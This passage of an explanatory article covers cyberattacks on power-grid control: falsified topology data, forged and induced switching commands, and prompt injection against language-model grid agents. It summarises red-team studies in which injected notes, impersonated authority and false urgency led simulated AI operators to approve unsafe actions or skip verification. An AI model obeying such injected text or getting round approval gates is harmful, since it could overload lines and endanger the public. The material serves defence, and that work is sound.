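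Some attacks don't require changing any meter values. In *One Breaker is Enough*, Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath (2015) studied an attacker who can falsify breaker statuses and block meter readings but can't alter the readings. Using the direct-current equations, they proved that if any such attack is possible on a grid, one false status is enough, provided the attacker blocks the right readings. The attacker doesn't need to know the grid's current state or the lines' reactances. On the three-bus grid at 150 MW, an attacker could report line 1–2 as open and block all three flow readings. The true injections would then be consistent with line 1–3 carrying all 150 MW, so the operator might cut generation to relieve an overload that doesn't exist. Losing every flow reading on such a small grid would look odd, but Deka and colleagues argue that large grids lose some readings every day, so a few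 more would cause little alarm.

### Protecting the record

Kim and Tong showed that undetectable attacks of the kind they studied become impossible once the operator secures a set of meters that covers the grid's lines in a particular way. The three-bus grid gives an idea of why. If the operator secures the meter on line 1–2, it keeps reading zero. Since bus 2 neither produces nor consumes power, line 2–3 must also carry none. With all lines supposedly closed, line 1–3 must carry none either, so the attacker would have to hide the town's entire supply.

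Encryption and authentication help secure meters, but Tong (2013) argued in *Man-in-the-Middle Attack on Power Grid* that they need to be combined with physics-based monitoring. Zhang recommends watching for sudden load shifts and for dispatch instructions that differ from past ones under similar conditions. Neighbouring control centres also exchange topology data, and an attacker on that link can hide an outage from one of them, much as happened by accident in 2003. Zhang's countermeasures for this include verifying the power exchanged between areas and sharing lists of the outages each centre is preparing for.

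### How learned components use the topology

A graph neural network takes the grid's connections as part of its input, and each layer combines every bus's values with those of its neighbours. Suppose a layer averages each bus's voltage angle with those of the buses connected to it. During the hidden outage at 180 MW, the true angles at buses 1, 2 and 3 are 180, 0 and 0, in the units used earlier. With the correct connections, the layer gives 90, 0 and 60. With line 1–2 wrongly included, the same weights and readings give 60 at every bus, which removes the large difference between buses 1 and 2.

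Haghshenas and Naeini measured this effect on a learned state estimator for a simulated 118-bus grid. The estimator predicts the next voltage angles from earlier ones. They removed one real line at a time from its topology data, then tried 406 versions with one extra line between nearby buses. The estimator's error was below 1 on their scale with the correct topology and considerably larger with the false versions. When they added a second graph that connects buses whose readings behave alike, errors under false topologies fell to around 0.01 in one design and 0.0001 in another.

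Those designs also far outperformed the original estimator even when it had the correct topology, so part of the gain probably comes from a better estimator rather than resilience to false records. Because the second graph is built from readings, it is most useful when the readings are true and only a status is wrong. An attacker who falsifies both readings and statuses for long enough could corrupt both graphs. The tests also changed only one line at a time, and the lines were not chosen to cause the most harm.

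Some utilities may also want to use graph neural networks to detect false data. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review, describes a method that can locate an attack even when part of the topology is missing. Missing data is easier to handle than data an attacker has chosen, and the review calls for tests against attackers who adapt to the detector.

A reinforcement-learning agent uses topology data to decide both when to act and what to do. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) describes an agent that stays idle until the most heavily loaded line passes a loading threshold. One graph neural network then predicts how far each possible action would reduce the loading, and a second helps choose from a shortlist. On a 36-substation grid, the shortlist holds 512 of 66,978 actions. The agent earned 94.6 per cent of the reward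 of a program that simulates every action one step ahead, and took about a two-hundredth of the time.

Suppose such an agent controls the three-bus grid, with a threshold of 95 per cent. Line 1–2 is open but recorded as closed, and the attacker has made the readings match. At a transfer of 150 MW, line 1–3 is at 125 per cent of its rating but appears to be at 83 per cent, so the agent does nothing. At 180 MW the line appears to be at 100 per cent, so the agent acts. But it won't close line 1–2, the obvious remedy, because its input shows that line as already closed. Both of the agent's networks use the same false topology, so neither can correct the other. A simulator that checks the chosen action against the same records would also miss the error.

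A language-model agent may get the topology from a diagram, an asset register or a switching log. RTE's prototype agents, for example, load a network file into a simulator. If the file wrongly shows line 1–2 as closed, the simulator will solve the network it was given correctly but report 120 MW on another line that is actually carrying 180 MW. A language model might detect a conflict that a solver would not, for example between the file and a maintenance note that lists line 1–2 as out for repair. But an attacker who can edit the diagram may be able to edit the note too. These points are inferred from how such agents work, and trials with falsified records would be needed to measure how often an agent detects the conflict.

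### False and unfamiliar topologies

An agent can also fail when the records are correct, because the grid has changed in a way that the agent's training did not cover. The table compares these cases at a transfer of 180 MW.

| Line 1–2 in reality | Line 1–2 in the records | Real flow on line 1–3 (MW) | Flow calculated from the records (MW) | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | 120 | 120 | Normal operation |
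| Open | Open | 180 | 180 | Real outage, correctly reported |
| Open | Closed | 180 | 120 | Hidden outage |
| Closed | Open | 120 | 180 | Phantom outage |

A correctly reported outage may be unfamiliar to the agent, but the grid readings and topology data are still physically consistent. If the agent handles the outage badly, engineers can train it on more outages. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) tests how well switching agents handle grid configurations outside their training data.

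More training of that kind doesn't help with a hidden outage, because the agent's input shows all lines in service, which is probably the most common configuration in its training. A detector for unusual inputs wouldn't flag this input either.

### What the competitions tested

Much of the research on switching agents comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that RTE started in 2019. Contestants train agents in a simulator called Grid2Op, which can include an opponent. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) describes opponents that disconnect a line without warning, to make agents more robust. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) reports that the opponent in the robustness track of the 2020 competition disconnected lines almost at random.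 One lost line could set off a cascade elsewhere, so agents had to recover quickly.

*Data Poisoning* (2024) reports that Pan and colleagues created a more dangerous opponent by training it against winning agents from the competition. The opponent disconnected lines, observed the results, and learned which disconnections did the most damage. Training a winning agent against this opponent made the agent more resilient.

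In all of these tests, the opponent attacks the grid but does not alter the data the agent receives. Grid2Op gives the agent the current topology at every step, so when the opponent opens a line, the agent's next input shows it open. The agent learns to reroute power after correctly reported outages, but not to check a line's reported status against the power flows. This training might even make false outage reports more effective as an attack, because the agent has learned to respond strongly whenever a line appears to be lost.

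### Tests with falsified inputs

Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing deception in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*. They trained a switching agent in the competition's simulator and put an attacker between the simulator and the agent. The attacker could query the agent but did not know its weights or have a model of the grid. It made small changes to the agent's input, while the simulated grid continued from its true state.

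Across 200 test samples, the agent's average reward fell from 202 to 42. Random noise of the same size reduced it only to 169. The agent rated its best few actions almost equally, so a small change in the input often made it switch between them.

Even without an attack, the agent performed poorly. It kept the grid running for an average of only 18 steps, or about an hour and a half, and results varied enormously between samples. Dogoulis and Cordy's agent, by comparison, lasted 2,017 steps on a 14-substation grid. A better agent might resist false inputs better, or its performance might drop further because it starts from a higher level.

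Chen, Arnold and colleagues also didn't separate switch statuses from other inputs, so their result doesn't show how much harm false topology data does by itself. Limiting an attacker to small changes makes sense for a flow reading, which can be off by 5 per cent, but little sense for a switch status, which is either right or wrong. Their mathematical framework also allows a limit on how many inputs the attacker may alter, which suits topology falsification better.

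Direct evidence on learned controllers is therefore thin. Haghshenas and Naeini tested falsified topology data on an estimator rather than a controller. Although Chen, Arnold and colleagues did test a controller, they did not isolate the effect of the topology data. Haghshenas and Naeini wrote in 2024 that there was limited research on how wrong topology data affects graph neural networks in power systems. A direct test would give a strong switching agent data that hides a real outage or shows a false one, with the readings adjusted to match. It would measure how often the agent overloads a line that it would have protected with accurate data.

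## Forged commands and hijacked AI agents

Falsified readings and records cause harm only when a person or a program acts on them. An attacker can also target the command that moves the equipment. Suppose bus 1 is sending 150 MW to the town with all three lines closed, and the RTU at bus 1 receives the command "open line 1–2". The command has the right format and names a real breaker, so the RTU opens it. Line 1–3 then has to carry all 150 MW and is overloaded.

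That command can reach the RTU in three ways. A forged command comes from someone with no authority to send it, such as an intruder on the control network. An altered command starts out genuine, as when an operator orders a different breaker open and an intruder on the link changes the breaker's number to that of line 1–2. An induced command comes from an authorised component that someone has misled. For example, an AI agent with permission to switch lines reads a tampered work order and sends the command through the proper channel.

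### What authentication can verify

MITRE ATT&CK's *Communication Authenticity* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and countermeasures, recommends protocols that verify both who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. One method is a message authentication code, a short tag that the control centre computes from each command using a secret key it shares with the RTU. The RTU repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the tags differ. An intruder without the key can't produce a valid tag for a forged command, and an altered breaker number no longer matches its tag. An intruder could still record a genuine command and resend it later, so each message also needs a timestamp or a number that is used only once. If an RTU is too old to do the calculation, the utility can put a small device in front of it to do so.

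Many utilities still use older protocols that lack these checks, even though secure versions have existed for more than two decades, as CISA pointed out in February 2026 (reported by MeriTalk). Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and fear of interrupting operations among the obstacles to switching. Some operators keep the old protocol and add a gateway that secures traffic between network segments, but messages the gateway doesn't cover remain unprotected.

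| Protection | Forged command | Altered command | Induced command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | Stops it, unless the attacker has taken over a valid account or workstation | Does not stop it alone, because the sender is genuine | Does not stop it, because the agent really is the sender |
| Message integrity | Does not stop it alone, because the forged message arrives unchanged | Stops it | Does not stop it, because nobody changed the message |
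| Access control | Stops it if the verified sender lacks permission | Stops it only if the altered command exceeds the sender's permissions | Stops it only if the agent lacks permission to open lines |

Even when attackers take over operators' workstations, as they did in Ukraine in 2015, monitoring can reveal that an intruder is at the controls. An induced command comes from the legitimate agent, so there is no impostor to detect. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Unauthorized Command Message* (2025) describes a monitoring rule that raises an alert only if the command can't be attributed to an authorised source for that equipment and function. A misled agent with permission to switch line 1–2 is an authorised source, so the rule would not raise an alert.

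Access control can still limit the damage, because an attacker cannot make an agent open a line if the agent's account lacks permission to do so. Once a utility grants that permission, however, access control does not check whether the agent has a good reason to open line 1–2.

### From a work order to a command

A language model only produces text, and the software around it turns that text into actions. The model's input includes the utility's standing instructions, descriptions of the functions the agent may call (its tools), the operator's request, and any retrieved documents or alarms. To call a tool, the model produces output that contains the name of the tool and the values to pass to it, such as a switching function and "line 1–2". The software calls the tool, adds the result to the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer.

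Opening a power line is an ordinary output for an AI agent that helps operate a grid. Rojas and colleagues describe an agent whose tools adjust generators, reduce load and switch lines. In one of their tests, the model must return each repair as a structured action with a rationale. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to propose which lines to open when a utility cuts power to reduce wildfire risk.

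Prompt injection exploits the mixing of an operator's requests with the documents a model reads. Suppose an operator asks the model to summarize a work order for line 1–2. The order contains an inspection date, a part number and a sentence saying that the line must come out of service immediately. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, its next output may be a switching command.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models don't distinguish between instructions and data, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current defences try to impose that distinction on them. To the model, "there is only ever 'next token'", as the agency puts it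 in a passage quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The agency thinks prompt injection may never be completely preventable. It compares a hijacked model to a "confused deputy", a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who has none.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) says that injected text can change which tool the agent selects, what values it supplies and how it interprets earlier results. On the three-bus grid, an attacker could make the agent open a line instead of checking it, choose line 1–2 instead of a harmless one, or treat a calculated flow of 150 MW on line 1–3 as acceptable.

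### Where the text comes from

According to Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, equipment descriptions, vendor documents, tickets and alarm notes can carry an injection into a control centre. Many of the people who write such text have no access to the control network and don't need it. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) distinguishes text planted where a model will later retrieve it from text, such as an email, sent directly to an automated system. A tampered equipment manual would be the first kind, and an outage request emailed to a utility would be the second.

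Malicious text can look like an ordinary work message. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that run communication networks, includes fake approvals, emergencies, vendor authorisations and updates to operating procedures, all of which resemble messages in real tickets. *SiLR* (2026) tests agents in simulated energy systems with a fake message from an operator demanding an aggressive set-point. In another of its attacks, everything the agent observes comes with a false statement that all readings are normal. A filter that looks for instructions would miss this statement because it contains none.

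Rafy compared two simple defences on a simulated 14-bus grid. A random generator stood in for a language model and was set to propose a harmful action about 84 per cent of the time. It produced 421 harmful commands in 500 attacked trials. A check that each command had the right format let them all through, because every command was well formed. A filter that looked for telltale phrases let 210 through. It stopped about half because Rafy gave telltale phrases to two of the four styles of injection, so the result doesn't show how well filters work in practice. The test illustrates how an attacker can avoid a filter by rewording the message.

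### How current models respond

Earlier models were easy to hijack. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cites a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a GPT-4 agent followed the injected instruction about a quarter of the time. Since then, developers have trained models to give more weight to trusted instructions. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which tested injections hidden in security logs, reports that current production models largely resist the blunt ones. Even so, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* concludes that the known defences reduce the risk but do not solve the problem.

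*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) reports the most recent test on an energy task, in which three Claude models had to decide whether groups of solar plants on a simulated 123-bus network could export more power. In the unsafe cases, approving the full increase would have pushed the voltage above its limit somewhere on the network. An attacker had falsified the solar plants' telemetry to hide this, but the agents could also read customers' meters, which the attacker could not change.

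Without any injected text, the agents usually read those meters though they weren't required to, and none approved an unsafe request in full. Xia then added a note, supposedly from the company managing the solar plants, saying that verification was not required. Each model faced 29 unsafe requests. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two without reading a meter. Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar plants making the request and none where the voltage would rise most. Opus 5.5 approved none. When Xia put a verification procedure in the agents' instructions, the note no longer led to any violations.

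These results are much better than GPT-4's, but 29 requests per model is a small sample, and the note did not adapt to the agents' responses. A low failure rate also protects less against an attacker who can keep trying. If Haiku's rate of 2 in 29 held for every attempt and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

### A simulated nuclear control room

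Attackers in a real control room could adapt. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive attacks on AI agents running a simulated nuclear power plant. In each test, the same language model runs all five agents: a senior reactor operator with final authority, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser.

The attacker can reach the team only through messages, which may appear to come from an outside body such as a regulator, from the plant's management, from a vendor or from an auxiliary AI system that the operators consult. A session lasts up to ten messages. After each one, the attacker receives a short summary of how the team reacted and can use it to write the next. The simulator monitors six safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core and keeping radioactive material contained. The attack succeeds if the simulator marks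 any of these functions as lost, so the result does not depend on anyone's judgment of what the agents wrote.

Lee and colleagues recorded attack sessions and replayed 149 of them against four models. All four are small by 2026 standards, although the researchers call them frontier models.

| Model | Sessions that ended in the loss of a safety function | Share of 149 | Sessions that defeated only this model | Most effective type of attack |
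|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 | Impersonating authority |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 | Impersonating authority |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 | Urgency |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 | Urgency |

Fifty sessions, about a third, defeated at least one model; 37 of them defeated exactly one, and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have largely different weaknesses. If the models had failed independently at these rates, about 55 sessions would have defeated at least one, so the failures overlap only slightly more than chance would produce. Some of the variety may be luck, because Lee and colleagues used a single random seed for each model, and the same messages might defeat a model in one run and fail in the next.

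Because the models failed on different attacks, one possible defense is to use several as a panel and carry out an action only if all of them accept it. On these recordings, the panel would in principle have stopped every successful attack. Lee and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because an attacker who knew about the panel could write messages that worked on all its members. A panel would also be slower and sometimes block actions the plant needs.

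The replays probably understate the danger, because a recorded message can't respond to what the new team does. When the attacker wrote fresh messages for each model, GPT-5.4-mini lost a safety function in 23.7 per cent of 574 sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5 per cent. The two models ranked the other way round in the replays, so a utility that looked only at replays could choose the wrong one. Impersonating authority worked best, succeeding in 37.8 per cent of the sessions where it was used against GPT-5.4-mini and 54.2 per cent of those against Haiku. Gradual escalation, in which the attacker builds trust before making the harmful request, was nearly as effective against Haiku.

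### Defences that helped only sometimes

Lee and colleagues repeated the fresh attacks with and without two kinds of defence. One was a set of ten guardrails, which included checks on where a message came from, a rule that two agents must agree on important actions and a requirement to cite an operating procedure. The other was the safety adviser, which reviewed decisions but could not veto them. Sessions started either in normal operation or shortly before a small leak of reactor coolant. The table shows the percentage of sessions that ended in the loss of a safety function. Each figure is based on about 72 sessions.

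| Starting condition | Guardrails | Safety adviser | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Off | Off | 26.4 | 38.2 |
| Normal operation | Off | On | 18.1 | 33.3 |
| Normal operation | On | Off | 20.8 | 33.3 |
| Normal operation | On | On | 1.4 | 43.1 |
| Coolant leak | Off | Off | 23.6 | 40.8 |
| Coolant leak | Off | On | 40.3 | 33.3 |
| Coolant leak | On | Off | 29.2 | 44.4 |
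| Coolant leak | On | On | 29.2 | 33.3 |

In normal operation, both defences together almost eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini but did nothing for Haiku. Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails failed because most of them act on structured messages, such as a formal request to operate a valve. Haiku more often wrote harmful decisions as ordinary prose, which the software that sorts actions did not recognise. They suggest that the adviser failed because it was the same model as the rest of the team and shared its weaknesses. When an attacker impersonated someone in authority, the Haiku adviser approved many requests that the GPT adviser rejected. Such an approval could make a false request look independently checked.

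The evidence that defences made things worse is weaker than the evidence that they sometimes failed to help. With the guardrails on in normal operation, adding the adviser raised Haiku's losses from 24 sessions to 31, a difference that chance could easily produce. It cut GPT-5.4-mini's losses from 15 sessions to 1, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the adviser also seemed to hurt GPT-5.4-mini during the coolant leak when the guardrails were off, where losses rose from 17 sessions to 29. The effect of a defence therefore depended on the situation as well as the model. A utility would need to test the exact combination it plans to use, and test it again after changing the model.

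The simulated plant is also very simple. It has 14 process variables that change by fixed rules, and each standard alarm depends on a single threshold. Losing a safety function means that these variables or systems reached a state the rules define as unsafe. A text simulator can show whether messages can lead a team of agents to take unsafe actions, but not whether a real reactor would have suffered damage, how long the operators would have had to recover or whether independent protection would have acted first. The simulation also has no human operators, so a program with fixed rules played the person who approves important actions. Sessions designed to manipulate that approval led to the loss of a safety function 37.5 per cent of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 49.2 per cent with Haiku.

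### Asking a person first

Most utilities that use language-model agents require a person to approve the agents' proposals. The approval has to come from outside the model's text. Otherwise, an attacker could write in a ticket that the shift manager has already agreed, and the model could treat that as approval. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a separate approval step for an assistant that works on a simulated model of the Greek transmission grid. When the assistant proposes a restricted action, separate software holds it until the operator confirms it on the dashboard. The confirmation uses a token that works once, expires after five minutes by default and is valid only for that operator, session and exact action.

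Mylonas and colleagues tested four language models in 1,416 runs, some of them with injected instructions, false claims of authority or reused tokens. With control software in place, no restricted action ran without approval. When they removed the software, the same model carried out the restricted action in all 45 runs that should have required approval. The restricted actions were only simulations of line outages and forecasting jobs, but the same mechanism could hold a command to open line 1–2 for approval.

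A test program played the operator and approved the proposals. The results therefore show that the models couldn't bypass the approval step, but they don't show that a person would use it well. In 3 of 60 runs, the assistant proposed an outage of one line when the request named two. The token matched the proposal exactly, so only an attentive operator would have noticed the missing line.

A person can catch mistakes that the agent cannot detect. A dispatcher may know that no work is planned on line 1–2, or can phone the crew named in the work order. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a dispatcher who monitors the grid at five-minute intervals and receives recommendations, each with a predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept one, ask for more information or simulate an alternative. A quick simulation of "open line 1–2" would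 show 150 MW on line 1–3, which would not appear in an approval window that displayed only the command and the agent's reason for it.

People also tend to rely on a system that is usually right, a habit called automation bias. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews evidence that it can weaken people's judgement even when they keep the formal authority to decide. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites inexperience, mental workload and trust in the system as possible causes. People are more likely to follow a system they trust more than themselves. Neither paper studied grid operators. Operators can also be too sceptical, as Swissgrid's staff were when they hardly used their first decision aid. But operators get little practice in spotting an agent's mistakes if it rarely makes them.

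The volume of requests also makes human review difficult. CAISO's agents process more than 500 outage requests in a night, and at two minutes each, a reviewer would need nearly 17 hours to check them. Reviewers with less time would have to concentrate on the requests the agents flag, and a hijacked agent might not flag a harmful one.

In theory, time pressure increases mental workload and makes people rely more on automation. Some experiments cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* found this effect, while others found that people relied on automation less when time was short. A hurried operator still has less time to run a simulation or phone a crew. An attacker can create that pressure by describing a false emergency. In Lee and colleagues' fresh attacks, urgent messages succeeded in 18.9 per cent of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 34.5 per cent against Haiku. A utility could require a simulation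 before every switching approval, however urgent the request sounds.

Even a careful operator can approve a harmful command if the evidence is false. Suppose an attacker falsifies the readings so that the town appears to need 100 MW when it needs 150 MW. A simulation of "open line 1–2" based on those readings would show 100 MW on line 1–3, safely below its rating. The agent and the operator would both judge the command safe because they relied on the same false readings.

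## Checking commands against grid physics before they take effect

A safety gate is a check outside the model that decides whether the control system may carry out a proposed action. For a grid command, a separate program calculates the effect on the grid and releases the command only if the result stays within limits. Suppose a tampered work order leads an agent on the three-bus grid to propose opening line 1–2 while the town is drawing 150 MW. The gate calculates that line 1–3 would then carry all 150 MW, which exceeds its 120 MW rating, and refuses the command. The calculation is the same whether the agent was hijacked or made a mistake.

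Engineers already do much of this checking by hand. Rojas and colleagues point out that engineers check a solver's results against voltage and line limits before using them in operation. Rafy's TwinGridShield, published in August 2026, automates the check for language-model agents. It accepts only a few types of command, such as changing a generator's output, opening a line or disconnecting some load. It applies each proposed command to a copy of the grid's current state and solves the direct-current power-flow equations. If a line would overload or part of the grid would be cut off, TwinGridShield sends nothing to the equipment, lists the broken limits and refers the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller. On a 14-bus grid, the whole check typically takes 0.18 milliseconds.

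### Older ways to use a component nobody can verify

The idea comes from industrial control. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described factories that kept outdated software because an error in an upgrade could stop production. Their simplex architecture lets a plant run new software alongside a trusted controller that can take over.

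*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose an engineer has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The engineer can run the fast program, check that its output is in order, and use the slow one if the output is wrong or late. Checking a list is much easier than proving that a complex program always sorts correctly. In a physical plant, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is the right one, so simplex checks only whether the plant would stay stable after it. The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the older 747, can handle.

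Shielding checks a reinforcement learning agent's actions before they take effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield in advance from safety rules and a simplified description of the agent's surroundings. The shield corrects only actions that could break a rule. The description can be rough, but it must allow for everything the real surroundings might do. The shield must also intervene before a violation becomes unavoidable, just as a car heading for a cliff must brake long before it reaches the edge.

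Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield on a simulated 14-bus grid. The shield simulates each proposed action a short time ahead and rejects those that would overload a line. In runs of up to 200 steps, a learned agent kept the grid running for an average of 164 steps alone and 188 with the shield. Random actions filtered for safety kept it running for only 102, so a system that blocks bad actions still needs a person or program to propose good ones.

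Researchers were also checking grid commands this way before anyone connected a language model to a control room. *Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks* (Lin, Slagell and colleagues, 2016) describes software that reads commands on the SCADA network and calculates their effect. On a 2,736-bus grid, this took about 200 milliseconds, with false alarms at 0.78 per cent and missed attacks at 0.01 per cent. The software used a shortened alternating-current calculation because direct-current results can be wrong by as much as 35 per cent. It did not hold commands back, and the researchers proposed undoing malicious ones with the automatic reclosing that relays already perform.

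Simplex, in which a verified controller is ready to take over from the learned one, is still the usual pattern for learned controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) places it at the centre of runtime operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground by using a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its backup. TwinGridShield has no equivalent manoeuvre, so it takes no action and requests help, which is safe only if the grid can tolerate the delay.

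### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let x be the state of the grid, u the proposed action and f̂(x, u) the state that the gate predicts. Let S be the set of safe states, in which the grid is connected and every line and generator is within its limits. The gate releases u only if

f̂(x, u) ∈ S

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside S under three assumptions: every command passes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the prediction is exact. The gate releases a command only if the predicted state is in S, so if the prediction is exact, the real state is in S too.

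An exact prediction requires an accurate network model and true data about the grid's present state. The table shows what happens on the three-bus grid when one of these assumptions fails.

| What is wrong | Proposed action | Flow the gate predicts on line 1–3 | Decision | Real flow on line 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Open line 1–2 at 150 MW | 150 MW | Refuse | 100 MW |
| Load falsely reported as 115 MW | Open line 1–2 at 150 MW | 115 MW | Approve | 150 MW |
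| True rating is 96 MW, recorded as 120 MW | Open line 1–2 at 110 MW | 110 MW | Approve | 110 MW, or 115% of the true rating |
| Line 1–2 is open, recorded as closed | Raise the transfer from 100 to 150 MW | 100 MW | Approve | 150 MW |
| The agent can contact the RTU directly | Open line 1–2 at 150 MW | None | None | 150 MW |

The last row is a matter of ordinary access control, and is easier to secure than accurate records and true readings. The agent must have no password or network route that reaches the equipment without passing through the gate. Mylonas and colleagues tested such a gate on their assistant for the simulated Greek grid. It holds restricted actions for the operator's approval, allows only listed tools, and limits the number of steps. It also fills in every number in an answer from the results of the calculation, so the language model can't invent one. All four rules held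 in 590 runs, and enforcing them added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

### TwinGridShield's zero

Rafy ran TwinGridShield on the same 500 attacked trials as the format check and the phrase filter. It released none of the 421 unsafe proposals and blocked no safe ones. A random generator produced the unsafe proposals at a rate Rafy chose, so their number doesn't measure how often an attacker could mislead a real model.

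The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. Rafy used the same equations, line ratings and grid state to label proposals as unsafe and to run the gate, so a correctly written gate would always match the labels. The result confirms that the software applies its own rules, but it doesn't show whether those rules match a real grid.

A second experiment did test this, by letting the real grid differ from the gate's model of it. With load readings wrong by up to 20 per cent at each bus, the gate accepted 5.63 per cent of unsafe actions. When the true line ratings were 20 per cent below the modelled ones, it accepted 30.09 per cent. When the modelled ratings were only 5 per cent too high, it still accepted 10.24 per cent.

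Rating errors did more damage than load errors because they all went in the same direction, while the random load errors partly cancelled out. An attacker would not falsify loads at random, so the 5.63 per cent figure does not show how well the gate would perform against a deliberate attack. A utility can allow for errors by setting the gate's limits below the recorded ratings, but the gate would then refuse more safe actions.

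### Harmful commands within the limits

A gate enforces only the limits its designers included. TwinGridShield doesn't check voltages, because its direct-current equations leave them out. It also predicts only where the grid will settle, not what happens on the way. In *Impact of Malicious SCADA Commands on Power Grids' Dynamic Responses*, Lin, Kalbarczyk and Iyer found cases in which the calculated end state showed no damage but the grid swung outside its permitted range before reaching it.

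An action that is safe when the gate checks it can also become unsafe later. Suppose the town draws 110 MW at noon and the gate allows an agent to open line 1–2 for repairs. By evening the town needs 150 MW, but the line can't be switched back on because a crew has taken it apart. The gate could have tested the action against the evening forecast, but then its decision would also depend on the forecast being right.

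Some harmful commands never break a physical limit. Blakely (2026), in *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss*, gives the example of small solar plants, which operators routinely order to cut output when abundant sunshine pushes the price of power below zero. An attacker with a valid password could send the same order when the power is needed. Voltages and line flows might stay within limits, in which case a physics check would let the order through.

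Blakely's check compares each command with 25 earlier ones sent to similar devices under the most similar conditions, including voltage, time of day, price and sunshine. It blocks the command if the value is too far from their median. Blakely tested the check on two simulated distribution networks, the larger with 8,500 nodes. It blocked 91.7 per cent of the commands in a simulated insider attack and 64.4 per cent in an attack that shut down all the small plants and batteries in a zone. It wrongly blocked 1.28 per cent of legitimate commands. A simpler check based only on whether the sender and value were familiar caught none of those attacks and blocked 16.26 per cent of legitimate commands.

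In the live simulation, Blakely's check blocked only 3.9 per cent of modest cuts in solar output at the wrong price, though it caught about half in a replay with a wider range of cuts. It doesn't cover breakers, so a utility would use it alongside a physics gate. It also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the readings.

### A grid that is already overloaded

Suppose line 1–2 is out of service and line 1–3 is carrying 150 MW. The plant beside the town can increase its output by 15 MW at a time. The first increase would reduce the flow on line 1–3 to 135 MW, which is still above the line's rating. A gate that allows only actions with a fully safe result would block this step and leave the line overloaded.

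*SiLR* describes a gate that allows an action to leave the grid in violation, provided that the action overloads no new line and doesn't noticeably worsen an existing overload. On a small simulated distribution network, a language model had to clear overloads that needed several actions. It succeeded in all 120 runs with this gate and in none with a gate that required a fully safe result after every action.

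Gates that add the overloads into a single score and require the total to fall work less well. The best one succeeded in 96 runs. Such gates can also permit dangerous steps. If two lines have overload scores of 10 each, an action that changes them to 19 and 0.1 reduces the total but nearly doubles one overload. *SiLR* blocks that action because it checks each line separately, but it allows a 5 per cent increase per step, which could let an overload grow by almost half over eight steps.

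The researchers then attacked the language model with false instructions and false statements that all readings were normal. In 60 attack episodes, the model never left the grid worse off than doing nothing would have, and no false report of recovery was accepted. With only 60 episodes, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. The researchers counted stalling separately, so an attack that only persuaded the model to do nothing useful would not have counted as a success.

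The zero also depends on the gate having taken the true state directly from the simulator, while the attackers could falsify only the data the model received. In a control room, the gate and the model would normally both rely on readings from the same substations.

Refusing a command or cutting off a suspect device can itself do harm. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lotto, Brighente and Conti, 2026) proposes making three separate decisions about a suspect device: whether operators can see its readings, whether state estimation may use them, and whether the device may send commands. An operator could then keep watching a meter without letting it influence automatic control. In a simulation of false data on a 30-bus grid, the researchers confirmed that removing a device's authority to send commands can itself have physical consequences, but they did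 not find a consistent improvement in control.

### When the gate reads the same false data

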